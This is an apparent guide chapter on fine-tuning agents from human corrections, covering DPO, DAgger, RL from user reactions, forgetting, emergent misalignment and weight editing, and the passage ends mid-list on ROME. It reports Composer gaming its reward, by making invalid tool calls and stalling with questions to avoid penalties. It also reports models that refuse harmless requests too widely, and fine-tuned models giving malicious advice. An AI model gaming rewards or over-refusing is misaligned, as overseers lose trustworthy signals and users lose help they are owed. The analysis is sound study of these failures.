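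Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". At the worst point in training, averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability had risen most.

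They attribute this to how a language model scores words. The model compares an internal summary of the text so far with a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each word, and related words tend to have similar vectors. DPO pushes the summary in the direction of the wanted word's vector minus the unwanted word's. Suppose each vector were a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would then push the summary in the positive direction, since −1 minus −2 is +1, and this favours "Yes" over both. The more alike the two answers in a pair are, the more their vectors cancel out, and the more the push may favour a different answer.

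Razin and colleagues also used preference training to try to make a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose two answers were most alike, by a measure based on the model's internal states, prevented the drop. This worked better than the common remedy of adding the supervised loss to the preference loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the wanted answers lose probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

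At T-Tech, preference training made the agent less accurate. Borovkov and colleagues started from a supervised model with 76.03 per cent accuracy and trained it on pairs of rejected and replacement actions. Accuracy fell to 69.97 per cent with DPO and to 68.73 per cent with Anchored Preference Optimization, a related method. They suggest that pairs built only from rejections overrepresent difficult cases, that in many pairs the operator preferred one action although neither was wrong, and that the same swaps recur. If operators often click a button where the model proposed a message, the model can reduce the loss by favouring clicks everywhere.

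Likelihood displacement may also have contributed. In about 27 per cent of the rejections the team analysed, the model and the operator had both written a message, and in some of these the operator had only softened the wording. Such pairs closely resemble those Razin and colleagues advise removing. Borovkov and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to tell whether displacement contributed. They also don't give the preference-trained models' accuracy on rejected cases, so the models may have corrected some of those errors while getting worse overall.

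For a team with a similar log, supervised training on the replacement is the safer first choice. If the team tries preference training, it should track the probability of the replacement, because the loss can improve even while that probability falls.

### Keeping the good steps around a rejected one

An agent usually takes several steps before someone rejects one. Suppose the shop's agent opened the right order, found the purchase date, looked up the returns policy and then proposed the refund. Only the last step was wrong, and the first three are worth learning. Training on the whole run would also teach the agent to propose the refund, while discarding the run would lose the three good steps.

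Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, give each step its own weight in the supervised loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action at step $t$ of run $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it. Harmful steps get weight 0 and all other steps get weight 1. The harmful step stays in the model's input, so training teaches the model what to do after a mistake without teaching it to make the mistake. For the refund run, the weights would be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, with the last for the reviewer's refusal.

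In a software-repair experiment, Slinko and colleagues collected 5,000 runs in which a stronger model had fixed a bug and 5,000 in which it had failed. They had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label the steps of the failed runs, which cost $660. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests.

| Training data | Problems solved |
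|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 7.0% |
| All steps of successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs without their harmful steps | 32.2% |

The advantage over discarding the failed runs is 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. That is small, given that two models trained identically except for the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average. With seven attempts at each problem, models trained by either method solved 45.8 per cent of the problems at least once. The benefit over training on every step is clearer, and Slinko and colleagues found it again when they repeated the training using only failed runs.

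The labels were poor. On 444 hand-labelled steps, the labelling model identified only 28 per cent of the harmful ones, and 40 per cent of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful. Masking the steps it labelled harmful in the successful runs as well lowered the result to 29.4 per cent, which was worse than training on the successful runs without masking.

A human rejection is a more direct label, but it marks only the step where someone objected. If the agent had opened the wrong customer's order at step one, the reviewer might reject the refund at step four, and a weight of 1 on step one would train the agent to repeat the original mistake. Someone has to trace the error to its source before setting the weights.

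### Collecting corrections where the agent goes

Supervised training on an expert's sessions also teaches an agent little about recovering from its mistakes, because the expert rarely ends up in the situations those mistakes create. If a support worker always opens the right order, for example, their sessions contain no example of how to recover from opening the wrong one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task and $\epsilon$ the chance that the trained agent errs at a step in situations the expert would reach. If $J$ is the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1, then

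$$J(\text{agent}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps for that error to spoil. An agent that has a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step, and gets every step wrong after its first error, will average about 2.0 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 7.2 in a 40-step task. An agent with the same error rate that recovers at once will average 0.2 and 0.4. The formula gives a worst case, and Ross and colleagues note that some problems come close to it.

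Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations the agent reaches:

1. Train a first agent on the expert's own sessions.
2. Let the agent work, perhaps with the expert taking some of the steps.
3. Record what the expert would have done in every situation that came up.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier ones, train again on the whole set, and return to step 2.

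With enough rounds, the extra loss is about $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to the task's length. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations collected over the rounds, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the shop's agent opens the wrong order, the expert can open another, so $u$ is small. A refund that has already reached the customer's bank is harder to reverse, so $u$ is larger and DAgger's guarantee is weaker.

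In one experiment, a program learned to steer a racing kart by imitating a human driver. Training on more of the driver's laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After five rounds of DAgger it almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. In a second experiment, on a Super Mario game, the conventionally trained program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it had never shown the program how to get away from one.

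*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ordinary imitation can also keep total error growing only in proportion to task length, rather than to its square. The result requires the logarithmic loss, which language models already use, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model capable of representing the expert's behaviour. Human reviewers often aren't that consistent, since two operators may handle the same chat differently. When they act on records the agent can't see, the model can't represent their behaviour either. Foster and colleagues still expect consulting the expert during training to help in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well.

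Two recent experiments tested the idea on language-model agents that repair software, with a stronger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let the agent begin each task, then had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. They trained the agent only on the expert's part of the runs that passed the tests. Compared with training on the expert's full runs, this improved results on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14 per cent for a smaller model and 13 per cent for a larger one. The team also filtered out successful runs that contained loops, such as reading one file piece by piece for 20 turns, because training on them could be harmful.

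*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger method. At each turn, a random draw selects either the agent or the expert to act, and it selects the expert less often as training goes on. The expert supplies its own answer at every turn, even when the agent acts. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved.

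| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on the expert's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller agent's choices differed from the expert's in situations the agent had reached by itself. The difference shrank and then grew again with supervised training but stayed low with DAgger, which fits the theory. The size of the gain is less certain because the table has one result per method, and Slinko and colleagues found that two test runs of the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points.

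In both experiments the expert was a model that could answer thousands of times, but a person can't label every turn. T-Tech's copilot comes close to this method with less labelling, because operators judge only some of its steps. Borovkov and colleagues call the loop "DAgger-like". Its corrections come from situations the agent reached itself, which an archive of human sessions can't provide. However, the corrections go out of date, because a retrained agent makes different mistakes and gets into different situations.

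### Learning from users' reactions

Sometimes nobody supplies a replacement, and engineers have only a reaction, such as a complaint or a user deleting what the agent wrote. Reinforcement learning turns the reaction into a number, the reward, and makes an action more or less likely depending on how the reward compares with what was expected. Li and colleagues show that this and the supervised methods all increase one quantity:

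$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

They differ in where the situations come from ($p_s$), who chooses the actions ($p_a$), and how much each example counts ($w$).

| Method | Situations | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | The expert's sessions | The expert's | 1 |
| DAgger | Increasingly the agent's own | The expert's | 1 |
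| Reinforcement learning | The agent's own | The agent's | Reward compared with what was expected |
| On-policy distillation | The agent's own | The agent's | How much likelier a teacher model finds the action than the agent does |

If the expected reward for the headset case is 0.2 and the rejection scores −1, the weight is −1.2, so training makes a refund less likely. Like the bare rejection, this weight doesn't specify the right action. If the run had 50 steps and only one score at the end, the weight doesn't identify the faulty step either.

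Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' live reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its own tests for regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the behaviour of the version being trained. DAgger keeps collecting new answers for much the same reason.

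In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error or group sizes. They also measure reactions rather than correctness, and a faulty edit may survive because nobody has noticed it. The signal is noisy and it takes large batches of data to see progress, according to Jackson and colleagues, so a business with a few dozen rejections a week couldn't train this way.

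Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and the team at first left out of training any example with an invalid tool call. If a good result scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success on a hard task, trying the task scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while an invalid call removes the example and carries no penalty. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. To fix this, Cursor kept those examples and counted them as failures.

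The other gap was that Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some requests do need clarifying, so penalising every question would have been wrong, but nothing in the reward limited the habit, and the rate of edits fell sharply. The team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

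The shop could have the same problem if it trains the agent only on refunds and refusals that a reviewer has judged, because the agent can then avoid every penalty by passing the customer to a person. The rejection rate would fall, but the agent would also be doing less of the work. The shop could detect this by counting handovers and unfinished cases as well as rejections.

Live reactions supplement Cursor's main training, which runs in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model attempts each task several times and receives rewards based on the quality of its solutions. It also receives rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The team watched for new habits and added rewards to discourage them when necessary, for instance when the model began to write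 long passages of reasoning in code comments. Each of these is a kind of correction, but a person first had to notice the habit and find a way to score it.

### A hint at the turn that went wrong

A single score is a coarse measure of a long session. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then finishes the job with hundreds of valid calls, the mistake will barely affect the final reward.

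Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct just that turn. Engineers insert a short hint into the text the model reads at that point, such as a reminder of the tools available. With the hint, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a suitable one a higher probability. The hinted model then serves as teacher for the same model without the hint. Cursor describes the loss only in words, but a common form for a hint $h$ at turn $t$ is

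$$L_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t, h)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are equal. This method is the on-policy distillation from the earlier table, with the hinted model replacing a stronger teacher. Training applies this loss only at the chosen turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole session.

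At the shop, the reviewer's reason could serve as the hint. With "working goods can't come back after 30 days" in its prompt, the agent might give refunding a probability of 0.05, refusing 0.9 and store credit 0.05. Training moves the probabilities it gives without the hint towards these. The reviewer doesn't have to write out a replacement action, and the teacher supplies a target for all three options, including store credit, which the DPO loss didn't constrain.

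The method works only if the hint changes what the agent does. If the agent still proposes a refund after reading the hint, the teacher repeats the mistake and there is no correction to learn. A quick replay with the hint would show this before training. Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but it reports results only for Composer 2.5 as a whole, so how much the hints contributed is unknown.

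A hint can also be too broad. If the reviewer writes "no refunds after 30 days" and forgets the exception for faulty goods, the teacher still gives the right answer for the working headset, and nothing looks wrong in training. The mistake would show only when a customer brought back a faulty headset after 40 days and the agent refused the refund.

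## Why fine-tuning misses related cases and changes unrelated ones

Fine-tuning the shop's agent on the rejected headset refund also shifts its decisions on other requests, because they depend on the same weights. Only some of those decisions should change. Which ones do change depends largely on how much their gradients overlap with the gradient of the corrected case.

### The effect of one training step on another case

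A case's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how quickly the loss on that case rises as the weight increases. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L_i$ the loss on the corrected case $i$, and $g_i$ its gradient. The simplest kind of training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. For a small change in the weights, the loss on another case $j$ changes by about its own gradient times that change:

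$$L_j(\theta') - L_j(\theta) \approx g_j \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

The dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Training on case $i$ improves the model's performance on case $j$ if the dot product is positive and worsens it if the dot product is negative. Suppose a model has only two weights, and that $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_i = (2, 0)$.

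| Case $j$ | $g_j$ | $g_i \cdot g_j$ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected case itself | (2, 0) | 4.0 | −0.40 |
| The same case, reworded | (1.8, 0.4) | 3.6 | −0.36 |
| A case the correction logically implies | (0.1, 1.9) | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| A near miss | (−1.5, 0.5) | −3.0 | +0.30 |

The reworded case gets 90 per cent of the benefit. The implied case gets almost none, although its gradient is nearly as long, because it depends on the second weight and the step changes only the first. The formula has no term for a logical connection between two cases, so the connection helps only if the model happens to use the same weights for both. This is also why a model can learn an edited fact but miss its consequences.

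The approximation ignores how the gradient of case $j$ changes during the step. The next term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_i^{\top} H_j\, g_i$, where $H_j$ describes the curvature of the loss. In this example, the term equals $0.02h$, where $h$ is the curvature along the first weight. A curvature of 1 would cancel the implied case's entire gain, but canceling the reworded case's gain would take a curvature of 18. When a predicted effect is small, even its sign is therefore unreliable. The gradients also change after every step, and real training averages over many cases and usually rescales the step for each weight.

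Even so, the first training step can help predict which unrelated answers will change. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code and tested it on questions unrelated to code. For each group of questions, Nadaf computed the overlap between the first training step and the gradient towards a harmful answer. This overlap correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model had moved towards harmful answers up to 375 steps later. Much of the correlation only reflects that some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The first step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards harmful answers than the first step on insecure code did, so the overlap is better at predicting which questions will shift than which data will do harm.

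### Learning the surface of the corrected case

A simplified refund agent shows why one example can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose it adds up a weight for each of four features (refund request, late, working, headset) and converts the total into $p$, the probability of giving a refund. Each feature has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. For such a model the gradient is $(p - y)x$, where $x$ is the list of features and $y$ is 1 if a refund is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overlap between two cases is then

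$$g_i \cdot g_j = (p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j)\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

and $x_i \cdot x_j$ is simply the number of features they share. If $p$ starts at 0.7 in every case, one step on the rejected headset with $\eta = 0.1$ has these effects.

| Case | Shared features | Right decision | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working headset, 40 days (the rejected case) | 4 | Refuse | −0.196 |
| Working kettle, 45 days | 3 | Refuse | −0.147 |
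| Faulty headset, 40 days | 3 | Refund | +0.063 |
| Working headset, 10 days | 3 | Refund | +0.063 |
| Working kettle, 10 days | 2 | Refund | +0.042 |

The late kettle and the faulty headset each share three features with the rejected case, so the training step makes a refund less likely for both by the same amount, which is right for the kettle but wrong for the headset. If the shop keeps training on this one example until its chance of a refund falls to 10 per cent, the chance falls to 19 per cent for the next three cases in the table and 34 per cent for the last, so the agent now refuses all five. With only one example, training changes all four weights equally. A language model has far more features, including details of wording and layout, and training can attach a correction to any of them.

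The same thing can happen when engineers choose a training method by its score on one test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems search for ways to train specific faults out of small language models. One fault was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing. When the systems received a score from only one benchmark (a standard set of test cases), their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed the gap by 2.0 per cent on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other.

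The automated researchers never saw the test questions, so their method can't have memorised them. Picking winners by a single score was enough to favour methods that suited that benchmark. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Three teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, each team working towards a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on benchmarks they had not worked towards, their winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

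### Applying a comment too widely

A written comment can cover many cases at once, but a model may then apply it to cases the reviewer never had in mind. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues tested this in *RLVF* (2024) with 100 comments, each meant for only some situations. One was a request to answer specific Python questions with code alone. It applies when a user asks for a queue written in Python, but not when a user asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, since that question mentions Python but needs an answer in words.

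The experiments compared several ways of getting a 7-billion-parameter model to follow the comments. The first score below measures how much better the model followed a comment where it applied, and 1 is the best score. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed on near misses and unrelated prompts, and 0 is the best score.

| Method | Follows the comment in scope | Changes behaviour out of scope |
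|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Supervised training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Supervised training, plus old answers to out-of-scope prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| DPO, plus old answers to out-of-scope prompts | 0.56 | 0.15 |

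Putting the comment in the prompt worked best where the comment applied, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. Asking the model to consider first whether the comment applied halved the unwanted change but also lost much of the wanted change. DPO alone did worst overall because its training pairs included only prompts where the comment applied, and nothing in the training kept the model's other answers the same. The last method, which Stephan and colleagues call C3PO, best balanced making the wanted changes with avoiding unwanted ones. GPT-4, another language model, judged most of the answers, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than the large differences between methods.

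More recent results show the same fault in safety training, where the model learns to refuse too widely. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues discarded any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The discarded methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2 per cent on another, while the accepted ones closed only 28.6 and 43.1 per cent. Some discarded models helped with as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests. Without the check on harmless requests, the highest scores would have gone to models that refuse nearly everything, just as a model that learned "refuse refunds" would pass every in-scope case at the shop.

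### Losing older abilities

Training on new cases can also damage largely unrelated skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The amount of damage seems to depend on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools in separate experiments. They trained dozens of versions with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, using many settings, and measured both the new skill and performance on six unrelated benchmarks. When they compared the best trade-offs from each method, reinforcement learning had improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old benchmarks, while supervised training had made similar gains only by losing older abilities. In tool use, which is closest to an agent's work, these losses were largest as the supervised models approached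 high accuracy.

How much a model forgot depended on how far it had drifted from the original, measured on the new task:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old model, $\pi_\theta$ is the new one, and the average is over new-task cases $x$. Drift explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. An engineer can compute drift during training without testing every old skill.

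A model tends to drift less under reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it already gives, than under supervised training, which pulls it towards whatever the expert wrote. Suppose that when the shop's agent refuses a refund, it sends a short message 90 per cent of the time and a formal letter 10 per cent. If training on a reviewer's corrections reverses those proportions, the drift is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$, although every decision is still a refusal.

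Supervised training doesn't have to drift this much. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image model on the correct labels that required the least drift, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. The choice of target answers therefore matters more than whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning. If the agent's own wording of a refusal is acceptable, a team can use it as the training target instead of the reviewer's letter.

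*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a change in wording can lead to a wrong decision. In its simplified model, each possible reply's score is the sum of one part for the decision and one for the wording, and the model gives the highest-scoring reply. For example, if refunding scores 1.0 and refusing 0.8, the model refunds. Training on refusals that always use the same phrase might add 0.5 to that phrase's score and lower the scores of other refusals to compensate, while the highest-scoring wording for refunds gains only 0.1. The best refusal now scores 1.3 and the best refund 1.1, so the model refuses, even though the average scores for the two decisions haven't changed. Liang and colleagues prove that this can cause errors on an old task when the new task's inputs differ on average from the old one's and the teacher favours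 one wording more strongly in one class of answer than in the other. They tested the result in simulations, so the size of the effect in a full language model is unknown.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the methods on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits that the original model relied on, but it learned the new task more slowly. These experiments all used small models, and learning a whole new subject is a bigger change than correcting a refund policy. They are a reason to watch for drift, but they don't show how much an agent will forget after a few hundred corrections.

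### When bad answers spread

Wrong training examples can have effects far outside their subject. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models sometimes gave malicious or illegal advice on other subjects. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers to the same questions didn't develop it.

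In training sets of 6,000 examples, the effect appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, or once 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The effect was easy to reverse in this experiment. After a model trained on insecure code was given about 120 examples of secure code, its share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained even after more training.

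However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training models on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a popular answer may still be wrong and its tone may differ from a careful assistant's. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison, with eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost no misalignment. They warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned.

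Before fine-tuning on a queue of corrections, it helps to know what share of them is wrong and what other data they will be mixed with. If a tenth of T-Tech's 40,000 corrections were wrong, the wrong ones would make up about 2 per cent of a training set that also contained its 170,000 log examples, but 10 per cent of a training set of corrections alone. A reviewer who is mistaken in most of her rejections, like the one in the earlier calculation based on *EduPanel*, would push the share of wrong examples above the level that caused trouble with health advice.

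Her corrections are more likely to teach the agent the wrong refund policy than to make it malicious. Most mislabelled corrections are acceptable proposals that someone reworded, or refunds that someone refused against the shop's own rules, and none of these studies trained a model on anything like them. Still, 25 per cent bad data is not a safe limit. Wang and colleagues found that with only 5 per cent, an internal feature linked to toxic characters had become more active, while the model's answers still passed every test. Asking a few questions on unrelated subjects is a quick precaution after any fine-tuning run.

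### Protecting old behaviour

Near misses are especially useful for rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new corrections. If the simplified refund agent trains on the rejected case alone, the first step lowers all four weights by 0.07. Suppose it also trains on two near misses, the faulty headset and the ten-day-old headset, with "refund" as the right answer for both. The first step then lowers the weights for "late" and "working" by 0.04 each, but lowers those for "refund request" and "headset", which don't matter to the correction, by only 0.01 each.

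Where nobody has written right answers, the old model can supply them. C3PO does this with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near misses})$$

The last two terms use the old model's answers as training targets, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly to protect them. Stephan and colleagues prepared 960 near-miss prompts and 960 unrelated ones for each comment, so the protection needed far more data than the comment itself. Protecting old answers can also weaken the correction: adding them to supervised training lowered the in-scope score from 0.47 to 0.37. If someone misjudges the scope and puts the late kettle among the near misses, the old model's answer, a refund, becomes a training target and the model learns the original mistake again.

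A drift penalty takes the old model's probabilities as its reference and adds a charge for departing from them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

If the penalty includes the corrected case, it works against the correction. The agent began with probabilities of 0.7 for a refund, 0.2 for refusing and 0.1 for store credit. Moving to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 gives a drift of about 1.6, while stopping at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives less than 0.4. A large $\lambda$ will therefore favour a half-learned correction. Applying the penalty only outside the scope avoids this conflict, but Stephan and colleagues found that a model trained this way was still much worse at following comments in scope than one trained with rehearsal. They suggest that the model needs some freedom to make small changes elsewhere. The penalty also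 requires engineers to run the old model alongside the new one during training, or store its probabilities beforehand.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers train while leaving the original ones alone. In the common form called LoRA, a large table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of width 64 has about 520,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A team can remove the adapter to restore the old model exactly, which makes it the easiest kind of fine-tuning to undo. Stephan and colleagues also added together adapters for two different comments, and over ten such pairs the model followed both almost as well as it had followed each separately. The cost is that the company has to store and test every adapter, and ten pairs say little about what happens with hundreds.

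A small adapter can still cause a large change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which the narrowest adapter, of width 1 and attached to a single table of weights, was enough to cause emergent misalignment. A small adapter limits how many numbers training can change, but the model may use the affected weights in almost every answer. Training with a small adapter therefore still needs rehearsal and testing on near misses.

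### Fixes that did carry over

The main experiments by Chen and colleagues are the best evidence that fine-tuning can repair more than the cases someone tests. They worked on ten faults, including deception, prompt injection and unsupported claims, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, the automated researchers proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and received scores on three to five benchmarks with different sources and formats. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed, so a method couldn't win by suiting only one benchmark. For example, a method that closed 70 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third would score only 21 per cent.

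Many of the methods used the precautions described above. About 74 per cent built training data from the model's own answers. One method for deception deliberately included near misses by using pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the fixes carried over in three ways:

- **A held-out benchmark.** The automated researchers never saw it. The top method beat the original model on it for all ten faults.
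- **Open-ended conversations.** Another language model, using an auditing tool called Petri, invented new situations lasting up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every fault and length.
- **Larger models.** The same methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

The size of the improvement varied. Anthropic, where part of the team works, reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception. But in the three-turn conversations, the chosen method for deception lowered the score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults together in an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent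 on their alignment measure, while the released model scored 72 per cent.

These results show that a correction made by fine-tuning can carry over to related cases when the people running it have several good tests of the fault. The reported method for each fault was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. A shop with a few dozen rejections has neither those tests nor that many attempts to choose from, but it could still judge each fine-tuned version on late kettles, faulty headsets and recent purchases together.

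The evidence on side effects is weaker. The team tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and rejected a method if its 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the original model's. Anthropic's summary says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues originally titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. That version says in its summary that general capability was "largely" preserved, but omits "largely" in its results. The retitled paper includes the word in both places, and the figures in its appendix support it. Instruction-following scores fell after training against each of the ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Arithmetic scores fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking.

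All of these models passed because the tests were small. With 200 instruction-following prompts, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before the check would reject the method. For a model that starts at about 60 per cent, the check would need around 9,000 prompts to detect a 2-point drop.

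## Editing a single fact inside the model

Weight editing is meant to write one triple into the model without the side effects of fine-tuning. Suppose the shop's model has mistakenly learned that the standard return window is 45 days. An engineer could try to overwrite (standard returns, window in days, 45) with (standard returns, window in days, 30) without any general retraining. After an edit like this, the model usually gives the new answer when someone asks about the fact in the expected way. It is much less reliable on questions that depend on the fact, in ordinary use, and after many other edits.

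### How ROME writes a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP, and ROME treats one table of weights in it, $W$, as a lookup table. The input is a key, a vector that represents the subject. The output, $Wk$, is a value, a vector that carries what the model remembers about that subject. The method has four steps:

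1. **Locate a layer.** The researchers run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then run it again with noise added to the subject's name. They restore one internal state at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs in the middle layers accounted for most of this effect.
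2. **Compute the key, $k_*$.** The model reads short random texts that end with the subject, and the researchers average the inputs to $W$ at the subject's last token.
3. **Compute the value, $v_*$.** A search finds an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", which helps to preserve its other knowledge of the subject.
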